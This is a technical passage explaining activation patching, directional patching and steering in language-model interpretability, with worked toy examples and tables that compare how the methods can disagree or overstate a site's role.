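A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the patch had as much effect as switching the whole prompt. Scores can be negative or exceed 1. They become unstable when the two prompts give nearly the same logit difference, because the denominator is then close to zero. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) dropped such pairs, which left 229 of 256 on one task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) instead divides the mean effect by the mean total effect, so a single pair with a tiny denominator can't dominate the score.

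The same patch can look large on one measure and negligible on another. Suppose only two answers are possible and a patch adds 2 to the logit difference. If the difference started at −1, the probability of the source answer rises from 27% to 73%, and the model's answer flips. If it started at −5, the probability rises from 0.7% to 4.7%, and accuracy doesn't change. A given change in logit difference changes the probability most when the two answers are nearly tied.

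Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared the total effect at the last token of the subject with the total at its middle tokens. The last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. The claim that the model recalls facts mainly at the last subject token therefore looks much stronger when effects are measured by probability.

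Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two Negative Name Movers, heads that lower the logit of the correct name. After Zhang and Nanda changed the second name, the model gave the original answer a probability of 0.03. Restoring a Negative Name Mover could lower this by 0.03 at most, barely enough to pass their detection threshold, and they missed one of the two heads. When they replaced all the names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both. They detected both heads in each case when they measured the logit difference instead.

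The logit difference also has a weakness. It starts at −4 in the landmark example, so a patch that only breaks the computation and makes Rome and Paris equally likely moves it to 0. That patch scores 0.5 without carrying any information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. They also recommend computing several measures, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

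### Patching along one direction

To test a direction, we copy only the value along it. If h_b and h_s are the base and source activations at a site and u is the direction, the patched activation is

h′ = h_b + (u·h_s − u·h_b)u.

Directional activation patching replaces the base activation's component along a direction u with the source activation's component along u, and leaves the rest of the base activation unchanged. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) use this term in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*.

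In the earlier example with three numbers, u was (0, 1, 0) and the difference-of-means vector v was (0, 4, 0). For the first question, the activations were (10, 0, 2) with the patient answer and (10, 3, 1) with the impatient one. Patching the component along u from the impatient run into the patient run gives (10, 3, 2), while adding v to the patient activations gives (10, 4, 2). The table compares the changes along u for this and other pairs, including a new question where the patient answer has the larger value along u.

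| Base and source | Base value | Source value | Change from patching | Change from adding v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, patient base, impatient source | 0 | 3 | +3 | +4 |
| Question 2, patient base, impatient source | 0 | 5 | +5 | +4 |
| Question 1, impatient base, patient source | 3 | 0 | −3 | +4 |
| New question, patient base, impatient source | 2 | 1 | −1 | +4 |

Adding v makes the same change in every run, while with directional patching the size and sign of the change depend on the pair. When a patient base is patched with an impatient source, the mean change over the questions used to build v is (3 + 5)/2 = 4, which is the length of v. In general, the mean of u·(h_s − h_b) over those pairs is u·v = ‖v‖, so directional patching makes the same average change as steering with a coefficient of 1. The change from patching in any one run is never longer than the full difference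 between the source and base activations.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, name two conditions for such a patch to have an effect. The two prompts must have different values along the direction, and later computation must respond to a change along it. A null result could come from a failure of either one, so anyone reporting it should also report the typical size of u·h_s − u·h_b. (Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee natural use, because a direction can combine two unrelated parts that each meet one of them. A later section takes this up.)

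Tigges and colleagues patched the difference-of-means direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b. At the best layer, the patch closed 73.9% of the gap in logit difference on simple made-up film reviews and flipped 81.8% of answers. On real review sentences, it closed 27.5% of the gap and flipped 17.4% of answers. If the gap is roughly symmetric around zero, an answer flips only when the patch closes more than half of it, which is why the flip rate is higher than the share of the gap closed on the made-up reviews but lower on the real ones. Patching a random direction closed less than 1% of the gap on both datasets.

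### A patch with a known answer

According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the code for that experiment patches the direction at every position of a layer. Copying the whole state at all those positions would have scored exactly 100% for any model and layer. To see why, let H_b and H_s be the base and source states at all positions after some layer, and let F be the function by which the remaining layers turn these states into a logit difference.

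1. Replacing H_b with H_s at every position makes the patched run output F(H_s), which is the source run's own logit difference.
2. The change is therefore F(H_s) − F(H_b), which is the total effect T by definition.

The proof assumes that the prompts have the same length and padding, that each layer reads only the previous layer's output, and that the run is deterministic. The same argument applies to patching the last position after the last layer, even if the prompts differ in length, because only the final normalisation and the output step remain.

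This means the complete-layer patch also tests the pipeline. If the result differs from T by more than rounding error, something is wrong. Perhaps the copy never took effect or went to the wrong layer. The test can't catch every mistake. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code of CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts, had swapped the base and source token positions, which affected 19 of its 29 tasks. A complete-layer patch uses the same list of positions for both prompts, so it would still have given T. Patching the last position after the last layer would reveal such an error when the prompts differ in length.

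As a check, Shih and colleagues replaced the last token's state with its value from the correct prompt after every remaining layer, and the model chose the target answer on all 64 prompts in each setting. This had to happen if the correct prompt itself produced that answer, because the model computes its output from the state set by the last replacement. Passing the check therefore doesn't show whether a particular site matters. When they replaced the state after only one layer, the effect in Llama was close to zero.

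Patching a single position carries no such guarantee, since later layers also read the other positions, which still have their base values. Tanyel and Ayvaz used film reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. By layer 10, patching the verb alone produced only 9% of the total effect. Patching some positions can also exceed the total effect. In Pythia-410m, patching both words together produced 120.3% of it at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, so a mixture of base and source states moved the answer further than the source prompt did.

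An effect measured at one site may change when another site changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one site at a time generally can't test for this. They measured the change for pairs of heads in the indirect object task. They changed an earlier head, then compared the output with the Name Mover patched and with the Name Mover held at its clean value. In the median run, the Name Mover's effect differed from its usual value by only 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest difference within a run was typically 17.4%. The test takes two extra runs for each combination of patches, and we can't assume that the differences will be as small in other circuits.

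## What each test measures, and why they can disagree

Steering and activation patching can give opposite results in the same model, at the same site and on the same prompts, even when both experiments are run correctly. The two tests change the activation in different ways, and they average the effects of those changes differently.

### Three effects to first order

Recall that a small change δ to the activation at a site changes the logit difference m by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of m, taken here at the base activation. Write Δ = h_s − h_b for the difference between the source and base activations, v for the steering vector and u for a direction. Averaged over many prompts, the effects are then:

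| Test | Change to the activation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | v, the same on every prompt | mean of g·v |
| Whole-state patching | Δ | mean of g·Δ |
| Directional patching | (u·Δ)u | mean of (g·u)(u·Δ) |

Steering measures how the output responds to one fixed shift, while whole-state patching measures how it responds to the change that a real source input produces on each prompt. In directional patching, the factors g·u and u·Δ correspond to the two conditions from the previous section, and a pair contributes nothing if either factor is zero.

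Tanyel and Ayvaz, who derive the two patching formulas, point out that the effects of patching orthogonal directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. Some of these effects can be negative, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole state.

The formulas also show where the tests diverge. Let v be the mean of Δ over the pairs, as in difference-of-means steering with a coefficient of 1, and let u point along v. Then

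mean(g·Δ) = mean(g)·v + cov(g·u, u·Δ) + mean(g·Δ⊥),

where cov is the covariance over pairs and Δ⊥ = Δ − (u·Δ)u is the part of each difference at right angles to u. Steering measures only mean(g)·v. Directional patching adds the covariance, and whole-state patching measures the entire sum.

The covariance is positive if the pairs that differ most along u also have the outputs that respond most to it. The Δ⊥ term covers all the differences that are not along u. These average to zero because v is the average difference, but their effects may not, because the output can respond to them in opposite ways on different prompts.

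### An unused direction for a concept the model uses

Suppose a model judges statements containing "larger than" or "smaller than", and its activation at some site consists of two numbers. We pair each false statement (the base) with a true one (the source). For "larger than", Δ = (3, 1) and g = (0, 2). For "smaller than", Δ = (3, −1) and g = (0, −2). Half the pairs are of each type, and the output depends linearly on the activation within each type.

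The first number is 3 higher when a statement is true, but no later layer uses it. The second number also depends on truth, but its sign is reversed for "smaller than" statements. Later layers correct for this reversal, perhaps by reading the type of statement from another position.

| | "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with v = (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole-state patching | +2 | +2 | +2 |
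| Directional patching along (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Directional patching along (0, 1) | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Steering with (0, 1) | +2 | −2 | 0 |

The mean difference is (3, 0), so steering with it has no effect at any strength. Patching the whole state, however, moves every answer towards "true". The model therefore uses information about truth at this site, but not the mean-difference direction.

Directional patching along (1, 0) is also null, so the steering test's null result comes from the choice of direction, not from adding a vector instead of copying values. The model does use (0, 1), but steering along it has an average effect of zero because the two types of statement respond in opposite ways. Reporting the effect separately for each type would reveal these opposite effects.

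The usual checks on a steering vector might not catch the problem. Every true statement lies 3 units further along (1, 0) than its false partner, so this direction could make a good probe. Braun argues that a constant vector steers unreliably when the activation differences point in different directions. Here the differences point in nearly the same direction, each with a cosine of 0.95 to their mean. But that cosine doesn't measure whether later layers respond to the difference.

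### Steering and patching compared layer by layer

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, ran both tests at the same site in Google's Gemma-3-4B. They chose sentences that the model translated well between one pair of languages but badly between another, such as Russian to English and Ukrainian to Chinese. They then changed the state of the last prompt token in the bad run, one layer at a time. To patch, they replaced it with the state from the good run on the same sentence or a different one. To steer, they added the difference between the average good and bad states, with a coefficient of 1.

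When the good run translated into English, they used chrF++ to measure how much the changed output overlapped with the correct English translation. Before layer 15, no intervention raised the score by as much as 2 points. At layer 16, copying the state from either the same sentence or a different one raised it by 28.5 points, and steering raised it by 29.4. The state at this site switched the output to English in much the same way for every sentence, so a fixed vector of natural size worked as well as a copied state.

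From layer 17, the site also carried content. Qian and Scherrer showed this most clearly with multiple-choice reading questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying the state for the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Neither copying the state for a different question nor substituting the average state ever did much better than the 25% expected by chance. A vector that is the same for every question can't specify which option is correct, so someone who tested this site only by steering could find the language switch and miss the content.

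### Where the first-order picture fails

The formulas above ignore curvature. A better approximation to the effect of a change δ is g·δ + ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of m. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the size of the second term relative to the first as a reliability score. When the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the first-order estimate, g·δ.

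This ratio is proportional to the length of δ, so a steering vector 77 times as long as a natural change in the same direction has a ratio 77 times as large. The first-order formula may therefore describe a patch well but be useless for steering at the same site.

It is hard to tell from the patched site alone how serious the error will be. Zhang and Wang found that most of it comes from how later layers respond. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The error can also be concentrated in a few components. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of it, according to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026).

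The approximation works best close to the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it at the last position after the last layer, using gradients taken halfway between the base and source activations. In 13 models, the first-order estimate of the whole-state effect had a median error of at most 3.8%. At nearly 4,900 earlier sites, directions trained to have a large effect exceeded the maximum the formula allows, mostly by changing where the model attended.

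### When steering needs an unnaturally large vector

Shih and colleagues tested whether steering works because it recreates the activation a model has when it performs a task. Their source prompts contained ten correct examples of the task, followed by a new question. The base prompts were the same, except that the answers were shuffled among the examples. The tasks were changing verbs from present to past tense for Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish for Llama-3.1-8B.

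They steered with *function vectors*. To build one, they selected the attention heads that restored task performance most on shuffled prompts, then averaged the heads' outputs at the last token over 45 correct prompts. They used separate prompts to choose the layer and coefficient, and so added the vector after layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama. They measured the difference in log probability between the correct answer and a fixed alternative.

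For comparison, they replaced the last token's state with its value from the correct prompt after every remaining block. This raised the outcome by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. The table gives the other effects as fractions of these increases, with 95% intervals, on 64 new prompts per model.

| Intervention at one site | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 [0.384, 0.720] | 0.824 [0.596, 1.084] |
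| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 [0.000, 0.016] | 0.017 [−0.002, 0.035] |
| Whole-state patch | 0.014 [0.005, 0.023] | −0.015 [−0.041, 0.005] |
| Prompt's own change Δ, enlarged | 0.612 [0.391, 0.856] | −0.101 [−0.325, 0.094] |
| Mean change from other prompts, enlarged | 0.613 [0.332, 0.933] | 0.085 [−0.085, 0.244] |
| Random vector | 0.175 [0.090, 0.270] | −0.316 [−0.501, −0.174] |
| Function vector for another task | 0.665 [0.505, 0.841] | −0.028 [−0.269, 0.192] |

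The full-size function vectors from the first section are 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shih and colleagues gave the last four vectors in the table the same length as the full-size function vector. In Llama, only the past-tense function vector clearly raised the outcome. In Qwen, the function vector for another task did at least as well, so the past-tense vector's success there is weak evidence that its direction is specific to that task.

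The mean change from other prompts is a difference-of-means vector. In Llama, it had no clear effect even at 26 times the natural size, although the function vector produced 82% of the reference effect at the same site. A researcher who had tried only the difference-of-means vector might have concluded that steering couldn't restore the task there.

If the effect were proportional to the vector's length, we would expect effects at natural size of 0.544/77 = 0.007 in Qwen and 0.824/26 = 0.032 in Llama. Both values lie within the measured intervals, so the near-zero effects at natural size are consistent with proportional scaling. We can't tell from these results whether the large vectors worked by a different mechanism or by scaling up a tiny effect.

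Another experiment suggests that the effect was not simply proportional. Shih and colleagues removed the part of each function vector that lay along the gradient, which should eliminate its first-order effect. The remaining vectors still produced 0.545 and 0.796 of the reference effect. However, rounding errors in a control vector exceeded the limit Shih and colleagues had set in advance, so they treat the result as inconclusive.

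They also tested whether the model quickly turned the added vector into a lasting representation of the task. If it did, subtracting the same vector a few layers later should leave the effect intact. In all 14 cases, across four tasks, early subtraction removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when they waited until blocks 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama to subtract the vector.

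Another experiment changed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Without steering, the models usually followed the new assignment, but the effect of steering did not switch to the newly correct label. This counts against the idea that the vector simply meant "give the correct answer".

Steering doesn't always need such large vectors. Nadaf steered with differences of means multiplied by 0.5 to 5, and at the best settings six models gave the correct past tense 82–98% of the time. Nadaf's vectors were differences between mean activations on prompts with and without examples. Shih and colleagues' base and source prompts contained the same words in the same format, which may be why their activations differed so little. The natural size of a change depends on the choice of base prompt, so multiples of it are comparable only between studies with similar prompt pairs.

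### The one-site patch as a null result

Replacing the last token's whole state after block 7 or 8 had no detectable effect in Llama and only about 1% of the reference effect in Qwen, so replacing the state at that one site was not enough to restore the task. The models may still have a state that represents the task, and that state may have an effect elsewhere.

The patch may have been too early, because the heads that supplied the function vectors were in later blocks (16 to 18 in Qwen and 13 in Llama). In the patched run, those heads could still attend to the shuffled examples at earlier token positions, so they probably produced much the same output as in the base run.

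Other experiments on translation support this explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qian and Scherrer found that patching the last token began to switch the output to English over layers 10 to 13. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 7B and copied the last token's activation from a prompt translating "book" into Italian into a prompt translating "lemon" into Chinese. Patches up to layer 11 left the answer as "lemon" in Chinese. Patches from layer 12 changed it to "lemon" in Italian, and patches from about layer 16 changed it to "book" in Italian. Neither study used the same prompts as Shih and colleagues, so the layers may not correspond exactly.

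The same timing affects how we should read the ratios of 77 and 26, which compare the function vector with the natural change at a site where the relevant heads have not yet written anything. The ratios might be much less extreme a few layers later.

Shih and colleagues chose each layer because steering worked well there. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, instead chose the layer where patching worked best on separate prompts. They saved the last token's state from a prompt with examples of a task, then copied it into a prompt with no examples. Across 18 tasks, copying this single state preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy the models achieved with examples. It could also override examples of a different task. When the prompt showed verbs changing from present to past tense, copying in the state for "-ing" forms made LLaMA-7B give the "-ing"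 form 95% of the time.

Patching a single position may fail, even at a well-chosen layer, if information about the task is spread over several positions. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that patching the last token worked for a task based on factual knowledge but left accuracy near chance (50%) for a categorization task.

Shih and colleagues acknowledge most of these possibilities, saying that the task state could be at another position or layer, spread over several activations, or built later in the network. They also tested only one task and one layer in each model, so the difference in specificity may come from the task or the layer rather than from the models.

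### An edit that later layers treat as a state

A mean-difference edit did work at natural size in the same paper's puzzle-tracking experiment, described in the first section. Shih and colleagues altered one written part of the puzzle's state in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves.

The edit used the difference in mean activation between the two values of the bit, computed separately for each value of the rest of the state. It added only the part of this difference that lies in a subspace of at most 16 dimensions, with no multiplier. After this edit, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases in the two versions of the puzzle, compared with about 2% after control edits.

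Shih and colleagues also tested an edit taken from a real occurrence of the altered state, where the next step conflicted with the one the new prompt required. The model took the step required by the new prompt 80% of the time in one version and 90% in the other. Otherwise it took the step that came with the copied state. Later layers were therefore using the altered bit as an input to the puzzle's rule rather than just repeating a copied answer.

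The result also depended on training. In the original model and in a model trained to give only final answers, a probe could read the written bit perfectly, but the next prediction followed the edited bit no more often than chance.

In the version of the puzzle where the full edit worked 91% of the time, an edit using only the leading direction pushed predictions the wrong way. Adding a second direction restored the effect. As in the example with two numbers, the direction that captured most of the difference between activations was not the one the model used.

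A function vector could also produce the right answer without making the same edit. In the other version of the puzzle, it produced the intended next bit 64% of the time, but at most 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace that Shih and colleagues edited. The vector may have changed that subspace indirectly through later layers, or changed the answer in some other way.

### Reading the two results together

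The table applies if the researcher ran both tests at the same site and on the same prompts, and compared the steering dose with the natural change.

| | Whole-state patching has an effect | Whole-state patching has no detected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steering has an effect | The site carries something that affects the output, and a fixed vector can supply at least part of it. Directional patching can test whether natural differences along that vector matter. Example: the switch to English at layer 16 in Qian and Scherrer. | The vector can control the output, but the natural state at this site is not enough to do so. Check whether the dose is unnaturally large and whether the information arrives at a later layer. Example: the function vectors in Shih and colleagues. |
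| Steering has no detected effect | The site carries something that the model uses, but the vector misses it or its effects cancel across prompts. Try directional patching and look at each type of prompt separately. Example: the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. | Neither test found a cause at this site. The information may be elsewhere, or may not have arrived yet. Test other layers and positions before concluding that the model doesn't use it. Example: the layers before 15 in Qian and Scherrer. |

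## Effects that do not show natural use

A researcher who gets a null result often tries again with something stronger, such as a larger dose or a direction trained to change the output. If that works, it doesn't show that the model used the site all along and the first test was too weak, because a strong enough intervention can produce an effect that the network never produces without intervention. The steering vectors in the previous section were dozens of times longer than any natural change, but the same problem can arise at natural size, even when the patch copies a value that the model itself computed.

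### How a patch can open an unused pathway

As described earlier, a patch along a direction works only if the two prompts differ along it and the output responds to it. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts:

- A *disconnected* part differs between inputs, but changing it never affects the output.
- A *dormant* part would affect the output if it changed, but it has nearly the same value on every input.

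Patching either part alone does almost nothing, but patching their sum can change the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two numbers, where the source and base activations differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient of the output is g = (0, 1), so the first number is disconnected and the second is dormant.

1. Whole-state patching adds (1, 0), which changes the output by g·Δ = 0.
2. Now take the direction halfway between Δ and g, u = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ along it by u·Δ = 1/√2.
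3. Directional patching adds (u·Δ)u = (1/2, 1/2).
4. The output changes by g·(1/2, 1/2) = 1/2.

The patch adds half of the difference in the first number to the second, which is the same for every input. Patching along the other diagonal direction, (1, −1)/√2, has an effect of −1/2, so the two effects cancel when we patch the whole state.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and the Name Movers use it in later layers. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, and earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to search the MLP's hidden activations and then the residual stream after layer 8. DAS trains a direction by gradient descent so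 that patching along it produces the answer the researcher specifies.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and the wrong name. At 100%, the two names are equally likely on average, and a negative value means the patch increased the difference. The connected part of a direction is what remains after removing the part that has no effect on later computation. For the residual stream, the removed part is the one that does not affect where three of the Name Movers attend.

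| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching one trained direction in the MLP's hidden activation removed almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole activation slightly increased it. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden dimensions to 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from anything later in the model. Most of the trained direction's effect depended on its component in those disconnected dimensions. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected component changed the effect little.

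Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a feature and one that uses it. The MLP receives the feature from the residual stream, so its hidden activations vary with the feature, and its output matrix can write in almost any direction. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even larger effect. The effect of a trained direction in such an MLP is therefore weak evidence that the MLP contributes to the task.

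### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues reproduced the main measurements but rejected the word "illusion".

An intervention can substantially reduce a model's confidence without changing its answer. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 roughly halves the logit difference and changes nothing in practice. This is true near a tie, but GPT-2 small starts far from one on this task. Its average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name, and the MLP direction reduces this by 46.7%, to odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to one signal, so three effects of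 this size together would flip the answer.

Wu and colleagues also object to testing a direction by removing its disconnected part. They apply this test to a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration, which turns an input x into three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal naturally travels through h₃, while h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. Patching along h₃ from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, and so does patching along the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Removing the disconnected part of the h₃ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect, so the test rejects a direction that Makelov and colleagues had called faithful.

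The 20% arises because Wu and colleagues used the shortened vector without rescaling it. Patching along a direction requires a unit vector, here (0, 2, 1)/√5, which returns the output to 5. But with or without rescaling, the test can't identify the faithful direction in this network, where the connected part of every direction lies along a single line. After rescaling, the connected part of the illusory direction is the same vector, so it passes too. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small's MLP, where the connected part can lie anywhere in 768 dimensions.

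The two papers differ most over what the MLP result means. Wu and colleagues explain it geometrically, arguing that natural activations vary in dimensions that later layers ignore and that a faithful direction need not exclude those dimensions. Makelov and colleagues concede that, in the small network, rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the illusory direction the faithful one. They also concede that the real MLP could contain two parts that both carry the signal and cancel. They think this is unlikely because similar directions appear with random weights and the same cancellation would have to occur in almost every MLP along the way.

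Patching can't easily distinguish between an MLP with two parts whose effects cancel and one with no part that affects the answer. A claim about the MLP as a whole doesn't depend on which is true, because in both cases changing its whole activation the way real inputs change it does not push the answer towards the wrong name. But the claim that the trained direction carries the model's position signal needs more evidence than the direction's 46.7% effect.

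Overfitting is a separate concern. Makelov and colleagues also trained directions on single pairs of facts, and Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction only has to return the source prompt's answer. Makelov and colleagues write in the conference version of their paper that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Overfitting can't fully explain the result for the indirect object task, since they tested that direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

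### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

The same mechanism helps explain why researchers could edit a fact in a layer even when activation patching did not locate the fact there, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023. The editing method, ROME, changes an MLP's output matrix from W to W + abᵀ. For a hidden activation x, this adds (b·x)a to the MLP's output. The vector b makes the edit respond to a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and a moves the answer towards a new city.

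Makelov and colleagues asked whether changing activations along a single direction v could imitate such an edit. Subtracting (v·x)v from the hidden activation changes the MLP's output by −(v·x)Wv. To imitate the edit, Wv must point along a, and v·x must vary with the subject as b·x does. The disconnected part of v contributes nothing to Wv, so it can make v·x vary with the subject without changing Wv. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they found directions that closely matched the edits. In the four layers where they compared the resulting probabilities, the directions without their disconnected part raised the new answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the largest possible increase.

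Patching a layer can give a null result even when editing the same layer works. The successful edit shows that we can insert a new fact at that layer, but not that the layer stored the old one, so it is no reason to dismiss the null result.

### A mean difference that switches on a silent unit

Neither training nor an unusually large dose is necessary for this kind of effect. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, built a small network in which an ordinary difference-of-means vector is enough. The network has three units, each of which outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise (this function is called a ReLU):

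- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The mean of class A minus the mean of class B is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
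| A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, plus v: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus v: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering moves both class-B activations into class A. In case 1, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation. In case 2, it comes from unit 1, which a natural class-A activation also uses. Someone who looked only at the scores would count both cases as successes and case 1 as the larger one.

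Grant and colleagues then moved each steered activation to the nearest point between the two natural class-A activations. Both effects disappeared, which they took as confirmation that the effects had come from leaving the natural range. However, the nearest point in both cases is the class-A mean, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network scores 0 and so doesn't classify as class A. Restricting an intervention to averages of natural activations can therefore produce a null result even when the network distinguishes the classes.

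The silent unit can also have effects that the original test misses. In an extended version of the network, it also feeds into a third class, C. With the steered activation from case 1, the network still outputs class A in most contexts, but a context signal too weak to produce class C on natural inputs can now produce it. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend repeating interventions in different contexts.

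An intervention can push an activation outside its natural range without affecting a claim about the output, as long as the unnatural part lies in dimensions that all later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues found that mean-difference interventions, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and DAS all moved language model activations measurably away from their natural distribution. They stress that this doesn't make the conclusions of such experiments wrong.

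### Why trained directions exceed the whole state

To first order, the effects of patching orthogonal directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the remaining directions together shift the output the opposite way.

A larger effect doesn't mean that a direction isolates the concept better. In the two-number example, keep Δ = (1, 0) but let g = (1, 1). Patching the whole state now changes the output by 1, and so does patching along (1, 0), the only direction in which the inputs differ. The direction halfway between Δ and g does better, with an effect of 1.207, because it leaves out an orthogonal direction whose effect is −0.207. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that the largest first-order effect of any single direction on one pair is

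½(g·Δ + ‖g‖‖Δ‖),

which exceeds the whole-state effect, g·Δ, unless the two vectors point the same way.

Training that rewards a larger effect favours such directions. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy. This loss keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable, even after the patch has moved the output as far as switching the whole prompt would.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions on 90 tasks in 14 models, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the last position after the last layer, where patching the whole state must give exactly the total effect. When trained with cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where a single direction could clearly do so. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. When they instead trained the same initial directions to match the total effect, the median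 deviation from it was 3.0%, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

The excess is large because the natural change in the activation is nearly perpendicular to the direction that affects the output. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle θ between them was 79.7°. When all pairs share one gradient direction, patching along the best single direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of patching the whole state, or about 3.3 times at this angle.

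The problem matters more for null results earlier in the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in their six smallest models. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect although whole-state patching had no detectable positive effect. The median of these DAS effects was 4% of the total effect, but about a tenth were above 43%. A researcher with a null result from whole-state patching could therefore train a direction at the same site and report a substantial effect.

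Many of these effects depend on attention. A trained direction can make a later head attend more to the patched position, even when copying the whole state would leave the head's attention unchanged. Holding attention weights at their base-run values removed 75% of the summed DAS effect at the 4,300 sites.

Directional patching along a difference of means is much less prone to this, because nobody chooses the mean difference for the size of its effect. Its effect, summed over sites and excluding the indirect object task, was 0.88 times that of whole-state patching. The average gradient gave 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between the two gave 2.11 times. An untrained direction can therefore also have a larger effect than patching the whole state if it combines what the inputs change with what the output responds to.

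### Benchmark scores and a proposed check

The same excess appears in published benchmark results. The median ratio of the DAS score to the whole-state score on CausalGym was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz looked separately at the ten tasks unaffected by the token-position error described earlier, and found that DAS scored above whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size. The other methods did so in 76 of 600 cases. This lead doesn't show that DAS finds concepts more accurately, because only DAS was trained to produce a larger effect.

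The result for Tigges and colleagues' trained sentiment direction is less clear. The direction scored 109.8% at a site where the whole state must score 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they got 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. That interval includes 100%, so the excess could be due to chance.

They propose three steps for anyone reporting a trained effect:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site. To allow for information spread over two positions, also measure what the site adds when patched together with another position in the layer, and use the larger effect.
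2. Divide the trained effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, do not treat the trained effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

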